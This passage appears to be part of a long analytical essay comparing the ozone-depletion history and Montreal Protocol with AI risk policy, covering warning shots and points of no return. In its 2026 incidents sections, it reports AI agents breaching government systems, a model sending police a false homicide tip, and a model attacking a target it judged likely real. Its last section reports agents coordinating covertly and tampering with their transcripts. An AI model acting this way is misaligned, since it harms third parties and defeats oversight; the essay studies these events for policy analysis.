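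The more basic problem was missing chemistry. In most of the stratosphere, chlorine from CFCs soon ends up in two compounds, hydrogen chloride (HCl) and chlorine nitrate (ClONO₂), neither of which attacks ozone. Only a small share of it is free to do damage at any moment, and this is why the models produced slow losses. But on the particles of the clouds that form in the Antarctic winter, the two compounds react with each other:

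HCl + ClONO₂ → Cl₂ + HNO₃

The chlorine gas (Cl₂) escapes into the air, and spring sunlight splits it into chlorine atoms. The nitric acid (HNO₃) stays in the particles. This worsens the ozone loss, because nitrogen compounds in the air would otherwise help turn the chlorine back into less reactive compounds.

This reaction hardly happens between gases, and the models included only reactions between gases. Molina and Rowland had written in 1974 that their calculations left out reactions on particles, about which scientists knew next to nothing. More accurate measurements of the reactions already in the models could not reveal a missing one, so the forecasts were based on better data but remained badly wrong about Antarctica.

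Farman's team correctly suspected chlorine but attributed its effect to the balance between two nitrogen oxides in very cold air, rather than to the cloud reactions that Solomon, Rowland and their colleagues proposed in 1986. Other scientists thought that winds were moving ozone around and that no chemical was destroying it.

### The treaty and the flights over Antarctica

Solomon led a first expedition of 13 scientists to Antarctica in the southern spring of 1986. At a press conference from Antarctica, she announced that they suspected "a chemical process" was fundamentally responsible for the hole. Many supporters of the weather explanation objected, and that November critics in a special issue of Geophysical Research Letters asked for stronger proof. The expedition had taken measurements from the ground and balloons, and Watson decided that the next one had to fly through the layer where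 the ozone was disappearing.

That expedition began in August 1987, cost $10 million and involved about 150 scientists and support staff. Its most important aircraft was the ER-2, a converted spy plane that could reach about 21 kilometres. James Anderson of Harvard built an instrument for it to measure chlorine monoxide (ClO), which chlorine produces as it destroys ozone. A second instrument measured ozone.

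The two explanations of the ozone hole predicted different amounts of chlorine monoxide. If chlorine was destroying the ozone, chlorine monoxide should be high where ozone was low, but there was no reason to expect unusual amounts of it if winds had simply brought in ozone-poor air. The instruments showed a very clear pattern of high chlorine monoxide where ozone was low. Almost half the ozone over Antarctica disappeared during August and September, and the scientists concluded that the weather had only made the chemical destruction worse. In a later review, Solomon (1999) included the large amounts of chlorine monoxide in the evidence identifying CFCs as the main cause.

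Governments adopted the Montreal Protocol on 16 September 1987, while the expedition was still under way. Benedick writes that the scientists announced preliminary results about two weeks later. According to NASA's history, Watson and Albritton flew to Montreal to brief the delegates on early findings. Albritton said that nobody put the work on the hole "on the table as a rationale" for the treaty, because scientists had not yet agreed on the cause. Both accounts can be true, since delegates could hear about the findings without treating them as grounds for a cut.

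The formal case relied on models. Albritton describes the forecasts that scientists gave the negotiators:

- If emissions kept growing by 3% a year, the world would lose about 10% of its ozone in less than 75 years.
- If governments soon froze emissions, the average loss over 75 years would be no more than about 2%. But the loss would be very uneven, at under 1% over the equator, 4% at the latitude of Madrid and as much as 7% at that of Oslo.

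Albritton thought the uneven ozone losses were perhaps the most telling point, because those at high latitudes were well outside the natural range. They gave negotiators a reason to go beyond a freeze.

Measurements outside Antarctica were much less useful. Some ground and satellite records suggested that ozone had declined in the 1980s, but sceptics at Montreal blamed dust from a 1982 volcanic eruption and drift in the satellite's sensors. NOAA cites a 1987 analysis of 36 ground stations that found an average change of −0.026% a year, with a margin of error of ±0.092%, which is indistinguishable from no change.

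The treaty covered the main CFCs and three halons, related chemicals that contain bromine. Countries agreed to freeze CFCs at 1986 levels, then cut them to 80% of those levels from mid-1993 and 50% from mid-1998. The original text, published by Britain's foreign ministry (FCDO, 1990), let producers exceed the 80% limit by up to ten percentage points, partly to supply developing countries. Albritton expected some countries to stay out of the treaty, so the 20% cut might amount to little more than a worldwide freeze. The signatories agreed to review the limits regularly in light of new science.

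### The Ozone Trends Panel and the phase-out

Watson had meanwhile set up the Ozone Trends Panel, with about 100 scientists from several countries, to find out whether ozone was also declining outside Antarctica. He wanted the panel partly to settle an argument inside NASA. Donald Heath, who worked on the satellite data, had told Congress that global ozone had fallen 4% in seven years, and Watson had testified that the evidence didn't support this.

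The panel reported in March 1988 that Heath's instruments had deteriorated in orbit, which made his figures suspect. But the ground stations did show a loss. NOAA reports that between 1969 and 1986, average ozone fell by 1.7 to 3.0% in the northern hemisphere between about the latitudes of Cairo and central Scandinavia. In winter the loss was 2.3 to 6.2%, whereas most models had predicted 0.8 to 2.0%.

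The 1987 analysis had found no ozone loss in similar station records, probably because it used a single worldwide average, which hides a loss concentrated in northern winters. The panel looked at latitudes and seasons separately and allowed for natural cycles in the Sun's output and in stratospheric winds.

The panel confirmed that CFCs were the main cause of the Antarctic hole as well. According to NOAA's *Antarctic Ozone Changes*, by 1987 more than half the ozone over Antarctica was disappearing in spring, and in places between 15 and 20 kilometres up, 95% of it was. No model had predicted so large a loss.

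It was now clear that the Montreal cuts were too small. Benedick recalls that chlorine in the stratosphere had reached three parts per billion, and that even holding it there would have made the Antarctic loss permanent. The level had to fall to about two. Halving CFC production would not have achieved this, because CFCs last so long that they would have kept accumulating even at half the rate of release. On Molina and Rowland's figures, emissions at half the early 1970s rate would still eventually have raised concentrations to 5 to 15 times their 1974 level.

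Governments tightened the treaty twice in the next few years. In London in June 1990, they agreed to phase out CFCs in developed countries by 2000 and brought the 50% cut forward to 1995. An international assessment in 1991 found that northern ozone losses had sped up in the 1980s, in summer as well as winter. It also reported that ozone over Antarctica had fallen as low as 110 Dobson units, about 60% below the level before the mid-1970s, according to NOAA. In Copenhagen in November 1992, governments moved the phase-out to 1996, with a 75% cut from 1994. DuPont, the largest producer, had already promised in March 1988 to stop making CFCs once substitutes were available.

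### Four meanings of "before harm"

Whether governments acted in time depends on which action and which kind of harm one has in mind.

| Governments acted before… | Date of that event | US spray-can ban (1978) | Vienna Convention (March 1985) | Montreal text (September 1987) | Agreed phase-out (1990–92) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| scientists had published a reliable measurement of ozone loss | May 1985 | Yes | Yes, by about two months | No | No |
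| scientists had established that CFCs caused the loss | Between October 1987 and March 1988 | Yes | Yes | Yes, by a few weeks at least | No |
| scientists had established a loss over populated regions | March 1988 | Yes | Yes | Yes, by six months | No |
| anyone had measured damage to human health | Not by 1992 | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |

The Vienna Convention came before the ozone hole was announced but after scientists had measured losses. The British team had been seeing low values since 1982, and Heath had told the US Environmental Protection Agency in 1981 that satellite data showed a 1% global loss, which the agency called "mildly suggestive". The 1978 spray-can ban came before anyone had recognised a loss, but October ozone at Halley had been falling since about 1975. If "harm" means the loss itself, noticed or not, then even that ban came after the harm had begun.

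**Attribution to CFCs.** This date depends on how much proof is required. In 1985 Farman's team suspected CFCs and had part of a mechanism. By late 1986 Solomon had a better mechanism and some supporting measurements. If that was enough, the treaty came after attribution. By the standard that critics demanded, the treaty came shortly before it. That gap is too small to support much of an argument, because if the talks had run a month longer, the signing would have followed the aircraft results, and governments would have been no more or less willing to act without proof.

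The treaty has a stronger claim to be preventive for ozone loss over populated regions, because countries signed it six months before the Trends Panel reported that loss. When negotiators promised to halve CFC production, the best statistical analysis of the ground station data showed no worldwide trend. But the promise became binding only when the treaty came into force in January 1989. The US Senate had approved the treaty in the same month that the Trends Panel reported.

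**Damage to health.** The evidence supports Harris and Raskin if they mean that governments acted before anyone had measured an injury. Benedick notes that in 1987 there was no evidence of more UV-B reaching the ground, and that the few available measurements showed less. UNEP's warnings about skin cancer were projections. However, skin cancer can take decades to develop and has other causes, such as sunbathing, so the lack of measured harm in 1987 is weak evidence that ozone loss had hurt nobody.

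### Did governments act on theory?

The US government acted before the harm in 1978. The answer is less clear for Montreal, where the official case for cuts came from models but the delegates all knew about the ozone hole. How much it influenced them is disputed. Benedick says most scientists still regarded it as an anomaly, but according to NASA's history it was very much on the delegates' minds.

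The theory correctly predicted that CFCs would reach the stratosphere and destroy ozone there, but it was wrong about how much ozone would disappear, how soon and where. People who expected a loss of a few percent over several decades had little reason to ban the chemicals outright, and governments acting mainly on the forecasts agreed to a cut that turned out to be too small. They agreed to a phase-out only after scientists had measured the loss and identified its cause.

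Still, the early treaty was probably worth having. Governments went from a promised 50% cut to a full phase-out in less than three years by revising an existing agreement. Without Montreal, they would have had to start negotiating in 1988 with the same evidence but no treaty to amend, and nobody can know how long that would have taken. The review clause also makes it unfair to judge the 1987 cuts as if they were meant to be final. Albritton thought the cuts matched the science of the time well.

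Solomon calls the hole a cautionary tale about being too relaxed about new chemicals. It doesn't follow that predicted dangers usually turn out worse than expected. Heath's claim of a 4% global loss was too alarming because his instrument was failing, and the Academy's estimates moved in both directions. This history shows that forecasters may be wrong in ways they can't see, but not whether the next forecast will overstate or understate the danger.

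### What an AI argument can use

In 1987 governments agreed to halve production of a profitable group of chemicals before scientists had settled whether those chemicals caused the ozone hole, and before anyone had established ozone loss over populated countries or measured harm to health. This gives AI risk proponents a strong enough precedent to answer someone who insists on proof of injury before any AI treaty.

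In the history of ozone depletion, governments never signed a treaty with binding cuts on theory alone, before any sign of damage. Someone who wants strict international limits before AI has done anything alarming can cite only the Vienna Convention, which contained no limits, and the 1978 ban, which applied in one country to products that were easy to replace. Whether recent AI incidents are a sign comparable to the ozone hole is a separate question.

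By 1987 scientists had also spent 13 years testing Molina and Rowland's idea, and they could forecast the ozone loss for each level of emissions. These forecasts were too low, but negotiators could use them to see which quantity to cut and roughly what each cut would achieve. Nobody can yet calculate how much a given limit on computing power, or a given delay in training a model, would reduce the chance of losing control of AI. If agreement at Montreal required such forecasts, the precedent is considerably weaker for AI. AI risk proponents have a better case if negotiators mainly needed to believe that the danger was real and that cutting the product would reduce it, though proponents still have to persuade governments of both points.

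## What a visible warning does: the ozone hole and AI incidents

A warning signal is an observed event that persuades people a predicted danger is real. The ozone hole is the favourite example. In the usual short account, scientists found the hole in 1985, people around the world became alarmed, and governments signed a treaty two years later. The Center for Humane Technology introduces its ozone podcast in much this way.

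People in AI safety usually call a visible warning a "warning shot". *Preparing for a warning shot*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, defines it as a public display of misalignment (an AI system acting against its developers' intentions) that falls short of an existential catastrophe. Some people who warn about AI risk expect governments to do little until a warning shot happens, and then to do a good deal. If they use ozone as the precedent, it matters whether the ozone hole actually led to the treaty.

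### Did the hole produce the treaty?

If Benedick is right that most scientists regarded the hole as an anomaly during the talks, it was of little use to the people asking for cuts. A negotiator who relied on it risked losing the argument if weather turned out to have caused the hole.

The timing gives his view some support. Earth Magazine's *Benchmarks* says world leaders acted quickly after the discovery, but adds that the Vienna meeting had already authorized UNEP to start talks on a protocol two months before the British paper appeared. Governments would probably have been negotiating in 1986 even without the measurements at Halley Bay.

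Other accounts give the hole much more credit. IISD's *Healing the Ozone Layer Through Diplomacy* says that the discovery struck the world with fear. Donella Meadows, an environmental scientist who wrote a newspaper column at the time, thought it had started "a terrific burst of research, environmental activism, and international meetings". She also noted that in November 1986 the United States went from asking other countries for a ban on aerosols to proposing a 95% cut in all CFC production. In *Reagan Administration Officials at First Dismissed the Ozone Hole. Here's What Changed*, Waxman reports that, according to former aides, the hole "hit home" for President Reagan, who had had a skin cancer removed from his nose in 1985. The aides were speaking decades later, and Reagan may also have had other reasons for backing the treaty.

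The two sides are partly answering different questions. The hole can't have determined the size of the 1987 cuts, since the official forecasts came from models that couldn't reproduce it. But the forecasts can't easily explain why governments that refused any limits in March 1985 accepted them in September 1987. Forecasts of ozone loss were no more frightening in 1986 than in 1979, when most of Europe saw no need to hurry. Between those years the hole had appeared, but CFC production had also started growing again, which is one reason to be careful about giving the hole all the credit. The hole probably made ministers and voters pay attention to a negotiation whose terms the scientists then settled on other grounds.

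The ozone hole's effect is much easier to see after the treaty was signed. *Protecting the ozone*, an article from the period, says that a heated argument about what the treaty would accomplish "halted abruptly" when scientists reached their conclusions about the hole in the winter of 1987–88. By then they knew its cause, which they hadn't known when governments agreed to the 1987 cuts.

### Personal, perceptible, practical

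Susan Solomon offers a more general explanation of why people acted on ozone. The Center for Humane Technology summarises it for readers interested in AI: people act, and institutions follow, when a crisis feels personal, perceptible and practical. Ozone loss was personal because it threatened people with skin cancer, perceptible because satellite maps showed it, and practical to solve because people could buy a different deodorant.

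The American experience of the 1970s fits two of these conditions. Benedick recalls that millions of shoppers stopped buying CFC sprays between 1976 and 1978, and the market collapsed before any government regulation. Nobody could perceive a loss of ozone, because nobody had yet reliably measured one. The practical condition seems to have mattered more. *Edward A. Parson. 1993. Protecting the Ozone Layer* (2011), a summary of Parson's history of the ozone negotiations, reports that American regulators chose aerosols because they considered them a frivolous and expendable use. Canada and Sweden did much the same.

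Yet most Europeans kept using spray cans, as Solomon herself told the Future of Life Institute. Their skin was just as vulnerable, and they had access to the same research and alternatives. Her conditions are therefore better understood as things that help people act than as a way to predict when they will.

### The summer of 1988

Climate change had its own warning less than a year after the Montreal Protocol. On 23 June 1988, during a severe American drought, James Hansen, who ran NASA's Goddard Institute for Space Studies, told a Senate committee that he was 99% certain the warming trend was not a natural variation. The New York Times put the testimony on its front page. Days later, a conference in Toronto called for a 20% cut in carbon dioxide emissions by 2005, but no government bound itself to that target. The IPCC and the framework convention soon followed. Binding targets came only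 later, with the Kyoto Protocol.

In 2001, Benedick blamed campaigners for part of this. He said some of them had used the heat to create a sense of panic, and magazines had shown the Empire State Building or the Eiffel Tower half under water. When the following summers were more normal, the public lost interest. The exaggeration also gave reluctant industries a reason to resist.

The world as a whole didn't cool down as his account might suggest, though he may be right about the magazines. 1990 was the warmest year then on record. Hansen's evidence was a global average built from thousands of thermometers over a century, which nobody can feel. People could feel a hot summer in their own town, but one hot summer is weak evidence of global warming. Pictures of the ozone hole, by contrast, showed the same thing scientists were measuring, and the hole came back every spring.

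Climate change also did not meet Solomon's third condition. In 1988, no replacement for coal and oil would have cost voters as little as a roll-on deodorant, so even a stronger signal might not have produced binding cuts.

### Two incidents from 2026

On 19 June 2026, an OpenAI agent assigned to research medical spending breached a statistics portal belonging to Medicare, Australia's public health insurance scheme, and retrieved some non-public data. Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026) gives the dates. OpenAI's security team had documented the breach by 12 August, after reviewing "billions" of agent runs. OpenAI emailed the responsible agency on 10 September, at an address meant for tips from the public, and staff first read the message a day later. OpenAI said it had found no evidence that the agent had reached patient records.

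The prime minister, Anthony Albanese, called the incident "completely unacceptable" but described its direct implications as minor. In November his government announced plans for an AI safety regulator. According to Information Age's *Australia plots AI crackdown after OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026), the regulator could heavily penalise companies that refuse independent checks of their models or fail to report cybersecurity incidents quickly. The government also accepted 18 recommendations from a review, including that agencies consider changes to criminal law, such as a new offence for developers who do not take reasonable steps to prevent harmful conduct by their models.

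Australia was already preparing AI laws for 2027, and ministers had been talking more toughly before news of the breach broke, according to The Straits Times' *Australia steps up response to AI after OpenAI bot breaches health system* (2026). The breach probably made these existing plans stricter.

The second case is a group of incidents that Anthropic reported on 9 October in *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (2026). Its Claude models had run commands on a server, submitted a sensitive form and reached restricted data on real websites, some of which belonged to American government agencies. One model sent a police department a false tip about a homicide. Anthropic judged the real-world impact minimal. IANS's *Anthropic says Claude AI took unintended actions on US government websites* (2026) says that the report prompted a White House directive telling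 AI firms to secure their systems, and that Anthropic restricted some kinds of internet access during testing.

### How they compare with the ozone hole

**Repeated measurement.** The British team had almost thirty years of readings from one station, and other stations and satellites soon confirmed the fall in ozone. AI incidents have also recurred, at more than one company, and OpenAI's agents got into at least four Australian government websites. But nobody outside the companies knows how many incidents occur per thousand runs, or whether that rate is rising. A company that searches its logs more thoroughly will report more incidents even if its models are behaving better. Csernatoni (2026), in *Humanity's Promethean Gap with AI*, similarly complains that AI companies keep considerable power to define the risks and the terms on which others examine them.

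Industry involvement does not necessarily ruin a measurement. In 1985 the British government stopped funding British scientists in Antarctica who were finding evidence of ozone loss, and the American Chemical Manufacturers Association paid for the work instead. According to Benedick, the association opposed controls but wanted the question answered one way or the other so that its members could plan. But other people could also measure ozone. In the AI incident, Australian officials could confirm for themselves that the Medicare portal had a security flaw, but only OpenAI could search the billions of runs.

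The cause of an AI incident can be easier to establish than the cause of the ozone hole was. Scientists needed more than two years to show that CFCs were responsible for the hole, whereas OpenAI itself reported that its agent had entered the portal.

The reason a model behaves like this is harder to establish. In July, Axios' *Anthropic's models compromised real-world systems during testing* (2026) reported an earlier set of incidents. Anthropic traced them to a misunderstanding with a testing partner that had left a test environment connected to the internet. This explains how the models could reach real systems, but not why they attacked them. They may have attacked because they mistook everything for a simulation. Anthropic tested this explanation by editing the record of one incident to include stronger signs that the target was real. Given the edited record, Claude Mythos 5 acknowledged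 that real harm was more likely but attacked anyway.

That is the same kind of test as the 1987 flights over Antarctica, because the competing explanations predict different results. The result counts against the innocent explanation, but it comes from one model and one incident, and it doesn't identify what in the model's training produced the behaviour.

The ozone hole was an example of the harm that scientists had predicted, though it appeared sooner and in a different place. It is less clear whether the AI incidents are examples of the harm feared by people who warn about AI risk. An agent that gets past a restriction to finish its task is doing on a small scale something they fear from far more capable systems. But they most fear a system that resists being stopped, and Anthropic found nothing like that in the incidents from its cybersecurity tests. The models kept to their assigned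 exercises, sometimes tried to stop, and never hid their tracks or worked with other agents.

A person can therefore accept every fact about the Medicare breach and still see it as a computer security problem. Most of the official response treats it as one. Reporting deadlines and better-protected websites are sensible remedies for hacking by AI agents, but they would do little about a superintelligence.

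### Do warning shots change anything?

Nate Soares of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, which campaigns for a halt to frontier AI development, argued in 2022 that AI warning shots would change little. His main evidence in *Warning Shots Probably Wouldn't Change The Picture Much* is Covid-19. Before the pandemic, some experts already wanted to ban gain-of-function research, which makes viruses more dangerous in order to study them. Few scientists do this work, and Soares considers its benefits negligible. He reasons that if tens of millions of deaths could not bring about a global ban on something so easy to give up, a smaller shock will not bring about a ban on AI, which is worth a great deal of money.

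Several people replied that this was only one example, and one offered the CFC ban as a possible counterexample. Another recalled the philosopher Anders Sandberg concluding that things are easy to ban as long as nobody really wants them, and said this applied to CFCs because industry could replace them. On that view, the ozone case supports Soares's argument more than it refutes it.

The writer Gwern Branwen has a different objection. A commenter under *The myth of AI warning shots as cavalry* quotes Branwen as saying that a warning shot is "a conclusion, not a fact or observation". An event that alarms one person can look to another like a minor bug that is easy to patch. The ozone hole supports Branwen's point, since according to NASA, its staff first mistook the satellite's readings of the hole for an instrument fault.

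*Will there be warning shots?*, an online supplement to a 2025 book by Soares and Eliezer Yudkowsky, adds that any AI disaster people survive will come from a fairly weak system. Companies could then argue that the remedy is a smarter system. The supplement allows that a shock can help people who already have a plan. Its example is the American officials who already wanted to topple the Iraqi government when the September 11 attacks gave them an excuse.

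*Warning shots for AI existential risk*, a 2026 analysis, turns such points into a checklist. An effective warning has to be likely, early enough, visceral, sudden, unexpected and clearly due to AI. It also has to turn people against further AI development, and a workable policy must be ready. The analysis finds weaknesses in every case it examines, from pandemics to attacks on power grids, but it leaves cases where AI systems act on their own to later work.

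The Medicare breach largely meets that list's criterion of being due to AI but falls well short on being visceral, since nobody was hurt. The ozone hole was far more unexpected, and a policy response was ready because UNEP already had its mandate to negotiate.

The events of autumn 2026 are the best evidence so far against the pessimists' view. Soares and Yudkowsky had described the world's reaction to earlier signs as "a collective shrug". A year later, incidents that killed nobody led to a White House directive and to plans for a new Australian regulator. Techdirt's *AI Agents Are Not Going "Rogue"* (2026) argues that the popular description of the agents is misleading anthropomorphism, but reports that recent events had led more researchers to call for a slowdown.

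This counts against the claim that people will ignore anything short of a catastrophe, but it is weaker evidence that incidents lead to the limits AI risk proponents want. Researchers were resigning and company heads were calling for a slower pace in the same months, so nobody can say how much of the attention came from the incidents. Australia also has no frontier developer to restrain. And after the summer of 1988, climate change received intense attention for a while, which led to new institutions but no binding emissions cuts.

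Attention to AI may also be harder to sustain than attention to ozone, because an AI company may be able to stop the incidents with a simple change, which no company could do with the ozone hole. If it cuts its models off from the internet during tests, as Anthropic partly did, the incidents may stop even if no one has found out why the models behaved that way.

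## Damage already committed: gas lifetimes, tipping points and AI points of no return

The Ozone Secretariat, the UN office that serves the Montreal Protocol, reports that countries have phased out 99.5% of ozone-depleting substances. Yet an ozone hole still forms every spring, because much of their chlorine is still in the stratosphere. The 2026 hole was large in area but shallower than other large ones, according to NASA's *Ozone Hole Reaches Its 2026 Maximum* (2026).

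In atmospheric science, harm can outlast its cause because a gas stays in the air for decades, the oceans respond slowly, or a system's own feedbacks have begun to change it. People who warn about AI risk describe something similar when they speak of a point of no return, after which people can no longer prevent a catastrophe, whether or not they can see it coming. They often merge these three mechanisms, although whether stopping the cause still helps depends on which one applies.

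### Long lifetimes

A simple equation describes how a gas such as a CFC builds up:

dC/dt = E − C/τ

C is the amount in the air, E is yearly emissions, and τ (tau) is the atmospheric lifetime, the average time a molecule stays in the air before something destroys it. Each year emissions add E, and sunlight in the stratosphere breaks down a fraction 1/τ of what is there. If emissions stop completely, the amount shrinks as

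C(t) = C₀e^(−t/τ)

CFC-11, once common in foams, has a lifetime of about 52 years, and CFC-12, the classic refrigerant, has one of about 102 years. After 50 years without emissions, 38% of the CFC-11 and 61% of the CFC-12 would remain.

A gas can keep accumulating even after emissions are halved, because the amount in the air stays constant only when emissions equal removal. By the same equation, the share of current emissions that would keep it constant is C/(Eτ). In the 1980s, scientists estimated that CFC emissions had to fall by about 85% just to hold the amount in the air at its existing level.

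| | CFC-11 | CFC-12 |
|---|---|---|
| Amount in the air (C) | 5 million tonnes | 8 million tonnes |
| Yearly emissions (E) | 350,000 tonnes | 450,000 tonnes |
| Share of emissions that keeps C constant | 27% | 17% |
| Cut needed to stop the rise | 73% | 83% |
| Eventual amount if emissions only halve | 9 million tonnes | 23 million tonnes |

The estimate of 85% was about right for CFC-12 and somewhat high for CFC-11. In 1990 the IPCC's first report put the necessary cuts at 75 to 85% for CFC-12 and 70 to 75% for CFC-11. Part of the difference comes from the lifetimes that scientists assumed at the time of the estimate. With a lifetime of 120 years for CFC-12, which is within Molina and Rowland's range, the formula gives a cut of 85%.

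The 50% cut agreed in 1987 would have let the concentration of CFC-12 nearly triple over the following centuries. The cuts needed to stop the rise were so large because the gases were new. Factories had been releasing them much faster than sunlight could destroy them, and concentrations were still far below the level at which destruction would match emissions. If emissions had been steady for several centuries, any cut would have lowered the concentration.

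E also doesn't fall to zero when factories close. CFCs keep leaking from old refrigerators and foam in building walls, so some of the damage was committed before the gas reached the air.

The 2022 scientific assessment projected that, if current policies stay in place, ozone will return to its 1980 level by around 2066 over the Antarctic, 2045 over the Arctic and 2040 elsewhere. Cassella (2026), in *NASA Confirms*, puts the ozone hole's recovery in the 2070s. WMO's *Small and short-lived 2025 ozone hole confirms long-term recovery trend* reports that ozone-depleting chemicals in the Antarctic stratosphere have fallen by about a third since 2000, relative to their level before the ozone hole. According to NOAA's *Scientific Assessment of Ozone Depletion* (2026), scientists have published the executive summary of a new assessment, and the full report is due at the end of 2026.

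These dates could slip. The treaty exempts ozone-depleting chemicals that factories use as raw materials for other products, because negotiators assumed that only 0.5% would leak. *Continuing Industrial Emissions are Delaying the Recovery of the Stratospheric Ozone Layer* (Reimann, Western and colleagues, 2026) found that about 3.6% leaks, and use of these raw materials rose by 163% between 2000 and 2024, according to Down To Earth's *Repair delayed* (2026). At current rates, the leaks would delay recovery at middle latitudes by 7 years, with a range of 6 to 11, to about 2073. Without that delay the date would be 2066, but WMO gives 2040 for the same latitudes, so the study must define recovery differently. It probably counts the years until chlorine returns to its 1980 level, which takes longer than the recovery of ozone itself.

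Cutting emissions has helped throughout. Ozone researcher Paul Newman, quoted by NOAA, estimates that the 2026 hole would have been 1 to 2 million square miles larger if ozone-depleting chemicals had still been at their 2000 level. A gas's long lifetime delays the benefit of cuts but never makes further cuts pointless.

### Committed warming

Carbon dioxide has no single lifetime, so the equation for CFCs doesn't apply. Plants and the surface ocean absorb some of each year's emissions quickly. Slower processes remove more, with mixing into the deep ocean taking centuries and reactions with rock taking many thousands of years. The IPCC's 2013 report estimated that 15 to 40% of the carbon dioxide people emit by 2100 would still be in the air after a thousand years.

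Models mostly find that warming nearly stops once net emissions reach zero, which suggests that past emissions have not made a great deal more warming unavoidable. Warming nearly stops because two slow processes roughly cancel. As the deep ocean warms, it draws less heat from the surface, which raises surface temperatures. Meanwhile, the ocean and land keep absorbing carbon dioxide, which lowers temperatures.

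The zero emissions commitment is the amount of further warming after emissions end. *Is there warming in the pipeline?* (MacDougall et al., 2020) compared 18 models in which people emitted 1,000 billion tonnes of carbon and then stopped. Over the next 50 years, the average temperature change was −0.07°C, and individual models ranged from −0.36 to +0.29°C. Much of the older talk of warming "in the pipeline" came from calculations that held carbon dioxide concentrations constant, which would require continued emissions.

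Even with zero emissions, temperatures would not come back down for centuries, and sea level would keep rising. Other greenhouse gases and the cooling effect of air pollution also complicate the result. Still, people who think it is too late to prevent further warming are mostly wrong about the physics.

The larger commitment is economic. Tong and colleagues (2019) calculated in Nature that existing power stations, factories, vehicles and buildings would emit about 658 billion tonnes of carbon dioxide if used for their normal lifespans. That was more than the total then thought compatible with limiting warming to 1.5°C. Nothing physical prevents a government from closing a power station early, but its owners, workers and customers have reasons to object.

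### Tipping points

A tipping point is a threshold beyond which a system's own feedbacks drive further change, often irreversibly. As the Greenland ice sheet melts, for example, its surface sinks into warmer air, which melts it faster. Past a certain temperature, the loss would continue without any more warming.

The *Global Tipping Points Report 2025*, by about 160 scientists led from the University of Exeter, concluded that warm-water coral reefs were already crossing their tipping point. Its central estimate for that threshold was 1.2°C of warming, with a range of 1.0 to 1.5°C, and the world had reached about 1.4°C. Peter Mumby, a reef scientist at the University of Queensland, accepted that reefs were declining but thought that some could adapt and remain viable even at 2°C.

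Other thresholds are less certain still. In a 2022 review in Science, Armstrong McKay and colleagues put Greenland's threshold at about 1.5°C of warming, with a range of 0.8 to 3.0°C, and expected the ice to take thousands of years to melt. Peter and Susanne Ditlevsen estimated in 2023 that the Atlantic current system that carries heat to northern Europe could collapse between 2025 and 2095. In 2021, the IPCC had medium confidence that the system would not collapse abruptly before 2100.

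People easily reduce these scattered estimates to a single point of no return. *Notes from the other existential risk*, an essay by a climate campaigner for people in AI safety, argues that the 1.5°C target had this effect. Scientists had pointed to many thresholds at different temperatures, some with effects that unfold over a decade and others over millennia. When 2024 became the first full year above 1.5°C, campaigners had to explain that they hadn't lost. Hattiangadi and colleagues also imply a single threshold when they warn that the AI race could hasten "the tipping point" for catastrophic climate change.

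Crossing a threshold isn't always final either. Ritchie and colleagues (2021), in *Overshooting tipping point thresholds in a changing climate*, showed that slow systems such as ice sheets can pass a threshold for a while and still recover if temperatures fall soon enough. Faster systems leave people much less time to bring temperatures back down.

### Model weights and published methods

Resources calls AI risk possibly irreversible on the grounds that a superintelligent genie would not want to go back into its bottle. AI risk proponents have proposed several other routes to a point of no return that don't require superintelligence. The size of a harm doesn't determine whether it is irreversible. Grey and Segerie (2025), in *The AI Risk Spectrum*, reserve "catastrophic" for harms that affect about a tenth of humanity but allow eventual recovery, such as the Black Death, and "existential"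 for harms from which humanity could never recover its full potential.

A model's weights are the numbers it learned in training, and anyone with the file and enough hardware can run the model. Once the weights have been released or stolen and people have copied the file, nobody can be sure of deleting every copy, so the weights are like a gas that nothing removes from the atmosphere.

But the analogy with a gas is also poor because most of the damage from leaked weights comes from the first copy, since further copies cost almost nothing. Each tonne of CFCs did roughly as much damage as the one before, so a late cut was still worth making. The danger from leaked weights can also fall over time without anyone recalling the file. If a leaked model is good at finding flaws in software, for example, companies can fix the flaws. Chan, Winter and colleagues (2026) explain in *What if automating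 AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?* that defending against a virus is harder, because it spreads by itself while someone has to manufacture and deliver each dose of vaccine.

A company can test a model before releasing its weights, but the tests may understate the danger. People keep finding ways to improve a finished model without retraining it from scratch. The weights could also be stolen before the company has finished testing.

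Stopping further releases helps with the next model but not with one already released. Even that help may not last long, since freely available models trail the best closed ones by only four months, according to a May 2026 estimate cited by Chan and colleagues. They also note that wider access to AI could have the benefit of keeping any one company or state from gaining too much power.

Once an AI model's weights are public, adapting to it is most of what society can still do. *Notes from the other existential risk* quotes researchers at GovAI, an AI policy research centre, who want more work on helping society adapt because controlling which systems people build becomes less feasible as the number of developers grows. Climate campaigners long regarded adaptation as surrender, which the essay calls a mistake.

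A model that could copy itself onto other machines and keep running there would be much closer to a tipping point. Chan and colleagues worry that future systems might form "persistent, difficult-to-contain networks". They cite as evidence the July 2026 attack on Hugging Face, in which roughly 1,200 OpenAI agents, meant to work in isolation, coordinated through a makeshift message board and tried to tamper with their own transcripts. A network would need much more than that to survive people trying to shut it down, including money or stolen computing power. Testers can measure whether a model has the necessary skills before anyone deploys it, but it is harder to test whether the model would use them.

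Nobody can withdraw a published AI training method. Chemists also still know how to make CFCs, but the ozone treaty worked anyway, because that knowledge is harmless without a factory. Frontier AI similarly requires a large stock of advanced chips, which governments could in principle restrict.

Better methods reduce the number of chips needed to reach a given level of performance. Ho and colleagues (2024), in *Algorithmic progress in language models*, estimated that the computing power required had halved about every eight months, with a range of 5 to 14. At that rate, a task that needs 64,000 chips today would need 1,000 in four years. A fixed limit on chips therefore protects less each year as long as research continues, whereas the chlorine left in the air does less harm each decade after emissions stop. Researchers can measure the trend in computing needs fairly well, at least for past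 models, and a pause on new methods would slow it.

### Dependence and gradual loss of influence

Economic dependence on AI is more like the power stations in Tong's calculation than like gases in the atmosphere. A hospital or bank that has reorganised around AI could go back, but it might have lost the staff who knew how to do the work. The same could happen inside AI companies. Chan and colleagues cite Anthropic's report that the share of its approved code written by AI rose from low single digits in January 2025 to over 80% in May 2026. The share of research and development work that AI completed with only high-level supervision rose from 1% in March 2026 to 26% in August. Chan and colleagues worry that people who do less of this work will lose the expertise needed to notice and fix problems.

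These figures measure how much companies use AI, not how well they would cope without it. A company could test that by switching its agents off for a week and seeing which work stopped. Governments already require banks to plan for the failure of important suppliers. Dependence usually builds up over years and organisations can rebuild lost skills, so it is unlikely to be a true point of no return. But it can make one more likely if a shutdown becomes so disruptive that nobody dares to order it.

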